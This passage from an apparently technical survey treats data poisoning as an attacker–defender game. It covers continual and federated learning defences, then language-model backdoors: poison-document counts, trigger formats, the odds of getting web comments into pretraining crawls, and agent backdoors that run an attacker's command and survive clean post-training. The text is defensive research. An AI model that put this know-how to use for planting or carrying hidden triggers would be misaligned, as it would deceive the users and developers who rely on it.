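Discarding tasks is useless when the attacker poisons nearly all of them. Against frequent, bounded noise that doesn't shift the average, Hu and Duan propose a "robust feature defence", which keeps every task but adjusts how much the learner relies on each one.

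The adjustment depends on the direction, meaning a combination of the model's parameters. In a spam filter, one direction might be the weight of a common word and another the weight of a rare one. A batch contains less information about the rare word, so a little noise in the labels can change its weight a lot.

Suppose a task carries 1 unit of information about a weak direction and 4 units about a strong one. The learner's squared error is currently 1 in each direction. Honest noise has a variance of 1, and the attacker can add a further 2, divided between the directions as it likes. If the learner gives the new task a weight of a in a direction with g units of information, and the attacker adds m there, the squared error becomes

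(1 − a)² × (old error) + a² × (1 + m)/g.

Without an attacker, the best weights are 1/2 in the weak direction and 4/5 in the strong one. With these weights, each unit of added noise does 0.25 units of harm in the weak direction and 0.16 in the strong one, so the attacker puts all the noise in the weak direction. The robust defence lowers the weights to 1/3 and 2/3. A unit of noise then does 0.11 units of harm in either direction.

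| Weights (weak, strong) | Total error, no attack | All noise in the weak direction | All noise in the strong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 4/5 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| 1/3, 2/3 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Like Ou and Samavi's mixture of filters, the learner's strategy leaves the attacker with no preferred target. The tradeoff is a slightly higher error when nobody attacks. With more directions, the learner protects the most vulnerable ones and treats the rest as if there were no attacker. If the attacker could add no more than 0.5 in this example, only the weak direction would need protection.

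### How far ahead the defence looks

The robust defence solves a new one-round game for each task. Zhao and colleagues showed that a learner loses almost nothing by taking tasks one at a time when there is no attacker. An attacker can make that loss larger, because choices that do equal harm today may not do equal harm later.

Suppose the second task in the example carries 4 units of information about the strong direction and none about the weak one. In the first round, the total error rises to 1.00 however the attacker divides the noise between the two directions. The defence assumes the attacker divides it as in the one-round equilibrium, which here is half and half, so it predicts a total error of at most 0.90 after the second round. But an attacker who looks ahead puts all its first-round noise in the weak direction, where the second task can't reduce the error, and the total error after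 two rounds is 0.96.

A learner who planned for both rounds could do better by using weights of 1/4 and 3/4 in the first round and 1/3 in the second. Its error after two rounds would be 0.92 however the attacker divided the noise, but its first-round error could reach 1.11. The difference is small here, and a real learner seldom knows what the next task will contain. But the defence is far-sighted only in that it accounts for an attack on the current task.

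Hu and Duan also state that their defence reduces the error faster than the EWC-like rule in the special case where the tasks settle down and the same directions stay protected. The error falls in proportion to 1/T under both rules, so any advantage is a constant factor. Even that advantage fades if the first task in the example repeats. The ordinary rule's worst-case error is then 0.28 after ten rounds and 0.0320 after 100. An attacker who always puts its noise in the weak direction can force an error of at least 0.26 and 0.0316 at those points, whatever weights the learner chooses. The defence therefore helps most early in training.

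### Tests on images

Hu and Duan tested both defences on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images in 100 classes. They shuffled each set's 50,000 training images and split them into 100 tasks of 500. For CIFAR-10 they trained a small neural network from scratch, and for CIFAR-100 they trained only a final linear layer on a large pretrained image model. They compared their defences with plain EWC and with a version of iCaRL, which stores a few old examples of each class and mixes them with the new data.

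In the test of rare attacks, the attacker poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks. Task-to-task verification detected all ten on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100 the model stayed about as accurate as an unattacked one. Plain EWC and iCaRL learned more slowly. On CIFAR-100, the attacks were barely visible in the accuracy results.

These attacks were easy to detect. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 numbers that described an image. Because of the shuffling, all the honest tasks came from the same distribution, so the learner never had to tell poison from a real change in the data, which is the main difficulty in the impossibility theorem. Random placement also had only about a 7% chance of placing three poisoned tasks in a row, which would get past the check.

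In the test of frequent attacks, the attacker poisoned every CIFAR-100 task with noise aimed at the model's most sensitive directions. The noise was much weaker, with a total squared change of 2,000 per task, compared with about 38 million in the shifted attack. The robust defence learned faster than EWC and iCaRL, though the paper shows this only in graphs. In a separate simulation with eight parameters, the defence reduced the error faster than the EWC-like rule, but the simulation covered only ten tasks, a period in which the defence's advantage should be largest.

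iCaRL did better than EWC under rare attacks and worse under frequent ones. On CIFAR-100 it stored 500 old images, as many as each new task contained. When attacks were rare, these images were mostly clean and kept the model from following the poison. When every task was poisoned, the stored images probably were too, and iCaRL had no penalty to hold the model in place.

### When tasks differ

The guarantees for both defences assume a linear model, an attacker who changes only labels, and a single true rule that all the tasks share. The first assumption is reasonable when a company retrains only the last layer of a large pretrained model. The CIFAR-100 test violated the second assumption because the attacker altered the images' features.

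The third is the most restrictive, because learners usually retrain to keep up with change. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small differences between the tasks' true rules would only add some error, but large ones could make old knowledge do more harm than good. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) analyses tasks with several true rules, but with random label noise instead of an attacker.

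When each task brings something new, an attacker can also damage tasks that haven't arrived yet. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) labeled every example in one task as a class that the model would learn later. They tested this on handwritten digits with iCaRL, which stores examples from earlier tasks. Accuracy on the later class fell by up to 62 percentage points, even though the later data were clean. Stored examples therefore don't always protect a learner from a single poisoned task.

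Less powerful attackers can also do lasting damage. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can alter only one task and can't see the model or any other task. They split CIFAR-10 into five two-class tasks and corrupted the images of one class in the third task, for example by blurring them. The learner stored no old examples and used a method that keeps a new model's answers close to the old one's.

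| Training | Final accuracy on earlier tasks | Final accuracy on later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One task at a time, clean | 62.3% | 63.9% |
| One task at a time, third task poisoned | 43.8% | 50.2% |
| All tasks together, clean | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| All tasks together, same data poisoned | 93.8% | 92.7% |

When the model trained on all the data at once, clean examples of the other classes were always present, and the poison did not harm performance on those classes. The attack would also have been hard for the learner to detect, because its validation images came from the same poisoned task.

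Pawlak and colleagues also tried a defence that saves the model before each task, checks how the task changed the network's internal activity, and restores the saved model if the change looks suspicious. It caught 80% of attacks on whole tasks and 60% of attacks on half the classes. But only 8% of the test tasks were poisoned, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 92% accurate. The defence's overall accuracy was 92.3% and 86.2% in the two cases, which implies that half or more of its alarms were false. The perfect results of task-to-task verification may therefore be due largely to its easier test.

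Average error can also miss backdoors, and Guo, Kumar and Tourani, in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, designed two to survive later updates.

### When the honest data react too

In all these studies, honest data stay the same whichever model the learner deploys. In practice, a recommendation system changes what its users like, and so changes the data it will train on next. Performative reinforcement learning is the study of such situations, where both the rewards and the environment's response depend on the deployed policy. The usual approach is to keep retraining on fresh data until the policy stops changing. The resulting policy is called performatively stable, which means it is optimal in the environment it creates.

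Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let an attacker corrupt a share ε of the data in every round. Their learner repeats four steps:

1. It deploys its policy and records what happens. In the corrupted records, the attacker can replace the reward and the state that followed the action.
2. To estimate how changes in the policy would affect its objective, it finds the median of the relevant values, keeps the share 1 − ε closest to it and averages those.
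3. It uses these estimates to compute a new policy.
4. It mixes in some random actions, so that every situation keeps appearing in the data.

The second step is a form of trimming, so even an enormous false reward hardly moves the estimate.

Pollatos and colleagues proved that the learner ends up near a stable policy, within a distance that grows with √ε, where ε is the poisoning rate, plus some terms that don't depend on ε. The square root arises because the objective curves like a parabola around its best point. A policy at distance x from the best one scores only about x² worse, so when poison distorts the estimated objective by an amount proportional to ε, it can shift the policy that looks best by about √ε. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 4% therefore doubles this part of the bound. Whether a better method could improve on √ε is an open question.

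This attack is frequent and shifted, and the false rewards can be as large as the attacker likes. It would count as indefensible by Hu and Duan's standard, because the error never reaches zero. The damage stays limited because each batch is mostly clean, so the learner can compare the poisoned data with clean data. Hu and Duan's attacker can prevent this comparison by poisoning a whole task.

The proof assumes that the environment reacts only mildly to policy changes and that poison makes up less than half of every batch the learner uses. Pollatos and colleagues tested the method on an eight-by-eight grid, where cells became less rewarding the more often the previous policy had visited them. With 1% of the data corrupted, ordinary retraining fluctuated more as the false rewards grew, while the robust version hardly changed. Raising the corrupted share from 0.5% to 10% made both versions less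 steady. The false rewards were random noise around a fixed value, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform against an attacker who adapts.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that repeated retraining leads to policies that are stable but suboptimal. The learner that always trims hard in the trimming game is in a similar position, since hard trimming is the best response to the hard poison it provokes. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that no method can guarantee stability without some assumption about how the environment reacts, even if the learner may randomise among several policies.

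## Training the defence against simulated future attackers

A learner can also prepare for future attacks by training its defence against a simulated attacker, a program that searches for damaging ways to poison the data. The learner then needs no formula for the attacker's best move, but the defence is trained only against the kinds of attack the program can produce.

### Practising on flipped labels

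Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, built FLORAL, which trains a support vector machine against an opponent who flips labels. This type of classifier decides by a weighted vote of its training examples. Each new example gets a score,

sum of (weight × label × similarity to the new example),

where every label is +1 or −1. The classifier adds a constant, and the sign of the result determines the class.

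Suppose spam is labelled +1 and legitimate mail −1, and a filter relies on three messages: two spam messages with weights 3 and 1, and a legitimate one with weight 4. A new message has similarities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 to them, in that order. With the constant at zero, it scores 2.4 + 0.2 − 2.0 = 0.6, so the filter classifies it as spam. Flipping the label of the spam message with weight 1 only lowers the score to 0.2. Flipping the one with weight 3 instead lowers it to −4.2, and the new message gets through.

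FLORAL's simulated attacker looks for examples with large weights. The model moves first and the attacker responds, so this is a Stackelberg game:

1. The attacker lists the B examples with the largest weights.
2. It picks k of them at random and flips their labels. In the experiments, B is twice k.
3. The model takes one small training step on the poisoned data. It then adjusts its weights to keep them within their allowed range and to give both classes the same total weight.
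4. The attacker sees the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

Bal and colleagues considered a zero-sum version in which the attacker maximises the model's training loss. They rejected it partly because that attacker would flip examples far from the boundary between the classes, where the changes are easy to spot.

The algorithm provably converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. The proof relies on the attacker flipping the same labels every time the model is near the equilibrium. The attacker in the experiments flips a random half of its list each time, so the theorem applies to it only loosely.

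The larger test used 50,000 film reviews. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, turned each review into 768 numbers, and FLORAL learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

| Training labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary support vector machine | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.3% |
| 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| 35% | 87.1% | 86.6% | 80.5% |
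| 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 77.2% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL is 9.2 points more accurate than RoBERTa. An ordinary support vector machine is already 8.7 points more accurate than RoBERTa, so training against a simulated attacker adds only about half a point.

FLORAL helped more on a synthetic dataset of 2,000 points in two dimensions. With 15% of the labels flipped, it ended at 91.7% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for the ordinary machine and 87.1% for the best other defence. With 25% flipped, FLORAL ended at 76.8%, the ordinary machine at 71.7% and the best other defence at 72.1%. Bal and colleagues found that FLORAL effectively corrected between 25% and 35% of the flipped labels.

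They flipped all these labels before training began, using rules that did not take FLORAL into account. The tests therefore show that training against one attacker can help against others, but they do not show how FLORAL would perform against an attacker who had prepared for it.

### The cost of exact foresight

FLORAL's attacker considers only the current weights and never sacrifices an immediate gain for a better position later. A learner might instead try to compute the best defence against an attacker who plans perfectly. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies how hard it is to compute such a defence for a program that acts step by step in an environment. The attacker can change the environment's state, what the program observes, the action it takes or the reward it receives, within limits that keep the attack hidden.

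The attacker has the easier problem. Once the defender's policy is fixed, planning an attack is an ordinary Markov decision process, which can be solved in polynomial time. The defender has to compare policies that each provoke a different attack. If the attacker can falsify observations, finding even a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard. Limiting both players to Markovian policies, which depend only on the current situation, doesn't remove the difficulty. When observations may be false, the defender has to plan with hidden information, which is already hard against a single attacker with a known strategy.

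McMahan and colleagues proved that the best Markovian defence takes only polynomial time to compute under three conditions:

- The program sees the true state, and the attacker can't falsify it.
- Rewards take a finite number of values, or the attacker can't alter them.
- Either the attacker wants only to harm the program, or the game has a fixed last round.

When the last round is fixed, the program works backwards from it. For each action it could take in that round, it calculates how the attacker would respond, then picks the action with the best outcome. It uses the value of that outcome to repeat the calculation for the round before. Because the attacker sees each action before responding, randomising doesn't improve the program's outcome.

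The test used a ten-by-ten grid, where a program has 20 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 point for each step on which it enters or stays at the goal and loses 20 whenever it enters a cell of lava. The best ordinary route earns 3 points, but it passes through an area where the attacker can interfere. An attacker who changed the program's actions lowered the score to −160, and one who falsified its position lowered it to −100. The computed defence still earned 3 because this grid had an equally short route between the two unsafe areas.

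A learner facing poisoned data rarely meets these conditions. It can read its own parameters, but it may not be able to tell whether they contain a backdoor. The computing time also depends on the number of states, which here are the possible models. With only 20 parameters, each rounded to one of ten values, there are already 10²⁰ possible models.

*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) studies a single round, in which a learner commits to a linear model knowing that someone will then alter the data to get the predictions they want. Finding the best model is also NP-hard in general, but the paper gives an efficient algorithm that does so when the loss is squared error.

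### A server that doesn't know its attacker

Training against simulated attackers can give an approximate answer when an exact one is out of reach. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, did this for federated learning. They call the contest a Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game, because the attacker's type is hidden, the server commits first, and the model carries over between rounds. It has these parts:

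- **State.** This is the current shared model. To keep the search manageable, both players' strategies use only its last two hidden layers.
- **Server's action.** In each round, the server picks three numbers: a cap on the size of every update, the share of extreme values to trim from each parameter, and the strength of a clean-up that restricts or removes suspicious neurons. The clean-up applies only to the model that clients finally receive, so it doesn't affect the next round.
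- **Attacker's action.** The attacker chooses the updates of all the clients it controls, also by setting three numbers.
- **Rewards.** The server's reward is higher when the cleaned model has a lower average loss. An attacker who wants to ruin the model gains when the loss rises, and one who plants a backdoor gains when images with the trigger get its chosen label.
- **Type.** The attacker's aim, method and settings, such as the trigger, are hidden from the server. The server starts with a probability for each type.

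Both players maximise their discounted total reward over all rounds.

The server can't train the defence on the clients' data, so it starts with 100 real images for MNIST or 200 for CIFAR-10 and uses a generative model to make many more. It then runs a small simulation of the federated system, with ten clients instead of 100. Li and colleagues use this simulation only to train the defence, as it is much too crude to produce a good image classifier. A model trained on the generated images alone reached only 57% accuracy on MNIST and 38% on CIFAR-10.

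### Choosing a policy that adapts well

Li and colleagues look for the server policy that does best after a little further training against the actual attacker. They call this a meta-Stackelberg equilibrium, after meta-learning, which trains a system to learn quickly. In an ordinary Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, the server picks the policy with the best average result over all attacker types and keeps it even after the attacker's behaviour has revealed its type.

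The two can differ a lot. Suppose the server chooses a filter setting x between 0 and 1, and two types of attacker are equally likely. The server loses 4x² against the first type, so its best setting is 0. It loses (1 − x)² against the second, so its best setting is 1. The server can adapt once, by subtracting a tenth of the slope of its loss from x.

| Starting setting | Average loss before adapting | Average loss after adapting |
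|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 1.30 | 0.06 |

A server that can't adapt should choose 0.2, because mistakes against the first type cause larger losses. If it can adapt, it should start at 0.8, close to the best setting for the other type, because the steep slope against the first type lets it correct a bad setting quickly. Until it adapts, however, it loses over three times as much as it would at 0.2.

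### How the two sides train

Li and colleagues train the attackers by reinforcement learning inside the simulation. Because such an attacker can send almost any update, it can imitate many known attacks. Each cycle of pre-training has four steps:

1. The server samples ten attacker types.
2. For each type, it copies its current policy and adapts the copy to that attacker.
3. It holds the adapted copy fixed while the attacker trains against it for ten steps.
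4. It works out how each copy should change to do better against its improved attacker, and moves the shared starting policy in the average of these directions.

After 100 cycles, the server begins the real training. It continues to adapt the policy for 50 rounds on MNIST or 100 on CIFAR-10, which is a tenth of the training in each case. The server can't measure its true reward during this time, so it uses generated images and simulated triggers to estimate it.

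In some experiments, the server also reconstructed clients' images from their updates and blurred them before use. This is hard to reconcile with federated learning, which is largely meant to keep such images away from the server.

According to the convergence theorem, the algorithm reaches a point where neither player can improve its result by more than about ε through a small change of strategy, though a large change could still help either player. Reaching this point takes a number of cycles proportional to 1/ε², and each estimate of a direction takes about 1/ε⁴ simulated runs. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many cycles and 16 times as many runs per estimate, or at least 64 times as much simulation.

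The theorem also assumes that one player's gain is always the other's loss. That is true of an attacker who wants to ruin the model, but a backdoor can succeed without raising the model's loss on ordinary images. The theorem further assumes, roughly, that an attacker in training can't get stuck on a poor strategy. This assumption is based on earlier experiments and has not been proved. Finally, the theorem covers a version of the algorithm that uses second derivatives, while the experiments use an approximation that takes less computation but follows a slightly biased direction.

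### Results against known attacks

The main comparison tests a simpler version of the defence, trained only against fixed attacks. Each cell below gives the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds, then the backdoor's success rate, which is normally about 10% for a model without a backdoor.

| Attack | FLTrust | FLTrust with clean-up | Meta-learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4%, 10.7% | 71.0%, 10.6% | 70.5%, 10.0% |
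| Untargeted | 70.7%, 9.9% | 70.8%, 10.4% | 71.1%, 3.7% |
| Backdoor split among several clients | 70.1%, 80.5% | 66.2%, 99.5% | 67.0%, 28.4% |
| Both at once | 70.1%, 76.2% | 60.3%, 84.2% | 69.3%, 21.4% |

The learned policy did far better against the split backdoor, though the backdoor still worked more than a fifth of the time. Tuning a fixed defence by hand meant trading accuracy for protection. With a loose cap on the size of updates, the model was 63% accurate, but the backdoor almost always worked. A tight cap reduced the backdoor's success rate to 44%, but accuracy fell to 36%. A policy that can change several settings in every round has a better chance of avoiding this trade-off.

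The policy had trained on these attacks, alone or in combination. All runs used the same random seeds, and the table has no error bars. For one backdoor not listed above, the accuracy and backdoor success reported for FLTrust with clean-up both match its results without any attack to four digits, which suggests a copying error.

Li and colleagues also used an untargeted attack to test whether the defence needs both stages of training. The figures for the full defence come from their other experiments with the same attack.

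| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 90.2% | 70.8% |
| Pre-training and adaptation | 89.5% | 68.6% |
| Pre-training only | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Adaptation only | 41.3% | 37.6% |

Without adaptation, the policy was barely better than guessing on CIFAR-10, where trimming extreme values gave 65.4% accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the simulation and the real system. The method may also contribute, because it selects a starting policy based on how well that policy performs after adapting. An attacker who strikes in the first few rounds would face the defence when it is weakest.

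### Does the simulated attacker need to learn?

The full version of the defence is trained against attackers that are themselves trained by reinforcement learning. Another version is trained against fixed attacks. When Li and colleagues attacked both with a reinforcement-learning attacker, the full version adapted quickly, while the other adapted slowly on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10.

Results were similar for backdoor attacks on MNIST. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 99% of the time against Krum, 90% against CRFL, a defence that limits updates and adds noise, and 21% against the full version of the defence trained on simulated attacks. But in the tests with learning attackers, the attacker trained only before the first round, against the starting version of the defence's policy, and stopped learning while the defence continued.

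Research on language models also supports training against attackers that learn. *CoDeL* (2026) trains defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. These attacks happen while the model is in use, so they aren't poisoning, but the training is similar. Against a fixed set of attacks, the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 4.5% in three rounds, after which the defence had little left to learn. Against an attacker that kept learning, the rate took ten rounds to fall from 29% to 3%. When only the attacker learned, its success rate rose from 27% to 66%.

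*GPT-Red* (2026) likewise found that attackers trained together with the defending models produced the most robust defences. Fixed attackers produced less robust ones, even when they could query the defending model to refine their attacks.

Two newer defences for federated learning adapt without being trained against an attacker that learns. In *FedStrategist*, Haque, Kamal and Hossain (2025) trained a program to choose the rule for combining updates as training proceeds, based on current measurements. They found no single rule was best in every situation. Palit's defence also learns how to respond, but when clients had very different data, its accuracy fell to 46% and the backdoor worked 61% of the time.

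A learned defence may not be necessary if the designer understands the attacks well enough. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) assumes an attacker with full information and groups backdoors by how far they push an update away from honest ones. Different kinds of defence catch different groups, so the paper derives rules for combining defences. No attack in its worst-case tests defeated the three best combinations. Li and colleagues had found that defences combined by hand interfere with each other, but they chose their combinations by tuning, without a theory of what each defence misses.

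### Attacks missing from the simulation

Training against simulated attacks may not prepare the learner for the attack it actually faces. Li and colleagues proved a bound on how much worse their defence can do against a new attack than against the simulated ones it was trained on. The bound depends on how much the whole course of training under the new attack differs from that under the simulated ones, so it is useful only when the attacks are very similar.

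For example, suppose a new attacker acts exactly like a familiar one in 99% of rounds and unmistakably differently in the other 1%. Over 200 rounds, the chance that the two differ in at least one round is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. The bound then allows the server to lose at least 87% of the highest possible total reward.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. The full version of the defence was not trained against the untargeted attack in the table of results, yet it did only slightly worse against that attack than a version that was. On MNIST, its accuracy was 86.5% against the learning attacker it was trained against, 86.9% against an adaptive version of the untargeted attack, and 87.2% against a learning attacker that could adjust only one setting instead of three. The last test was easy, because an attacker with fewer options should do less harm.

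The defence did much worse when the backdoor's trigger was unknown to the server. It was trained on artificial triggers designed to be as harmful as possible, but the real trigger still worked almost half the time at the end of training. When the trigger was known but the attacker's target label wasn't, results were unstable because the policy sometimes defended the wrong label. Trying to reconstruct the trigger from the model during training reduced the damage in both cases.

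The simulation also needs reasonably representative data. When the server's set of real MNIST images was cut from 100 to 20, it had no examples of two of the digits, and the model's accuracy under attack fell from 90% to 69%.

### Attackers who expect the training

An attacker can also simulate the defence. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) tried this against adversarial training, in which the learner alters each training image slightly to make it as hard as possible to classify. Adversarial training mainly protects against evasion, but earlier research had found that it also weakens many poisoning attacks.

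Their attacker tries to make the learner mislabel a particular test image. It trains its own classifier the way it expects the learner to, then uses that classifier to design nearly invisible changes to 4% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, they compared this attack with Witches' Brew, an earlier attack designed for ordinary training.

| | Learner uses ordinary training | Learner uses adversarial training |
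|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew | 95% success | 0% success |
| New attack | 40% success | 62.5% success |

A defence that had completely stopped the earlier attack failed more than half the time against an attacker who expected it. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of images in 200 classes, the attack's success rate rose from 32.5% to 97.5%. The attacker also needed to guess the learner's type of network correctly. When the learner used a different type, neither attack changed the label of the unaltered target image on either dataset.

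The table also shows that the attacker succeeds much less often when it guesses the learner's choice wrong, so the learner could gain by being unpredictable. If it chose ordinary training 53% of the time and the attacker couldn't see the choice, either attack would succeed about 51% of the time. That is better for the learner than 62.5%, but it would give up its protection against evasion in about half of its training runs.

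Zhang and colleagues also tried to lower accuracy on all test images. An earlier method adds faint noise to every training image, while theirs puts a small visible sticker on each. They suggest people could use the stickers to deter others from training on their pictures without permission. The learner chooses how far to alter each image, measured here in steps on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel brightness.

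| Largest change the learner makes | Clean data | Faint noise | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88.8% | 51.4% | 70.3% |
| 8 | 81.5% | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| 12 | 72.3% | 74.1% | 66.0% |
| 16 | 62.0% | 63.6% | 60.4% |

A learner that expects the noise can defeat it by raising the limit from 4 to 8, but it then loses seven points on clean data. An attacker who expects this will use stickers instead. Raising the limit further makes the stickers less harmful, but mainly because the model becomes worse even on clean data.

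These attacks target training on altered images, not defences such as FLORAL or the meta-Stackelberg policy, which train against simulated poisoning. A learner could add the new attacks to its simulation, and the attacker could then look for others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker split the training set and poison each part with a different method. The learner would then have to run several defences at once, which could take a lot of computing power.

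## How the game applies to language models

Most of the learners discussed so far were small classifiers, and their attackers could see what one batch of poison achieved before sending the next. Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it, mostly from the web. In post-training, it uses smaller sets of examples and human ratings to learn to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can try to poison the data in either stage.

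Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, which is known as retrieval. A false page can then change an answer without changing the model. News reports often call this poisoning too, but a developer can undo it by blocking the page, which would not remove what a model had already learned in training.

### Players, rounds and delays

| | Web crawl | User feedback | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
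| Who can interfere | anyone who can publish a page or comment on one | anyone with an account | anyone who can publish a page |
| One round | a crawl and the model release that uses it | an update on new ratings | a question and its answer |
| What the attacker sees | the released model's answers | the updated model's answers | the answer, often with its sources |
| Wait for a result | often many months | until the next update | hours or days |
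| Does the model change? | yes | yes | no |

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who posted a made-up ranking of technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. That is too fast for a developer to have trained and released a new model, so despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching. An attacker who targets retrieval can adjust their text every day, while one who targets pretraining may wait months and still not know which of their pages, if any, had an effect.

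Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. A developer that publishes its filters gives up some of this advantage, because attackers can test their text against the filters before posting it.

### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much poisoned data it takes to plant a simple backdoor in a language model during pretraining, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard dataset for each size had about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the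 smallest. Some of the smaller models trained on half or double the standard amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, continued with a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and ended with several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text, which is how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeable gibberish.

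The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

In post-training, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success.

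Gibberish is easy to teach and does little harm. The researchers didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survived post-training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean data. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on other people's web pages:

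1. About 3.4% of the pages in a large web crawl had comments.
2. Software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the comments.
3. Of the pages with those comments, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying these gives 0.13%. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data, though only about 6,500 of those pages would have comments. The real number of pages to try may be higher, because the researchers simulated the comments and didn't account for websites' hidden protections against bots. Their comments also averaged under 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough.

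### More harmful behaviour needs more poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, including the poison, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The results below are for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. A prompt counts as a success for the attacker if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

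| Poisoned documents | Share of the data | Trigger | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | a company's name in a file path | 92.7% |
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | a rare string of characters | 10.5% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | a rare string of characters | 1.4% |

The last figure comes from a single training run, and the matching run with 500,000 documents reached 20.0%. Ten times as many documents as in the gibberish study therefore produced only a weak backdoor. But the first result shows that a strong backdoor can survive clean post-training. The trigger in that result can appear in a user's own request without further action by the attacker.

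Model size had opposite effects in two of these studies. Hu and colleagues' attack became more successful as models grew. Graf and colleagues used poison to make models favour one brand over another. After post-training, this effect was smaller in larger models. The two attacks differ in many ways, so neither trend can be safely extrapolated to much larger models.

*SilentCall* (2026) also found that in post-training, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Across 161 runs on one 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model tended to misbehave even without the trigger, which would expose the attack.

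### Why the poisoning rate can mislead

Most guarantees for poisoned learners depend on the poisoning rate, ε, which is a sensible measure when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share of the pretraining data at random and found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of ε. Adding clean data lowers ε and so reduces this kind of damage, but it gives much less protection against a backdoor that needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents.

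As with other targeted attacks, a low average error can hide a backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.00016%, the lowest achievable error under the formula ε/(1 − ε) is also about 0.00016%. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a model with that error rate can fail every time the trigger appears. Experiments show the same problem. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in small image classifiers worked at least 96.7% of the time, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

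Adding clean data can sometimes make a poisoning attack more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, none of which contained a German word, and the copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

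With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were. Clarke and colleagues suggest that when every example contains both the name and the number task, nothing teaches the model to connect German with the name in particular. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the hidden trait. This result is a problem for the filtering games, in which each poisoned point does a fixed amount of harm that depends on its own position, and for a developer who inspects examples one at a time or tests a suspicious dataset by itself.

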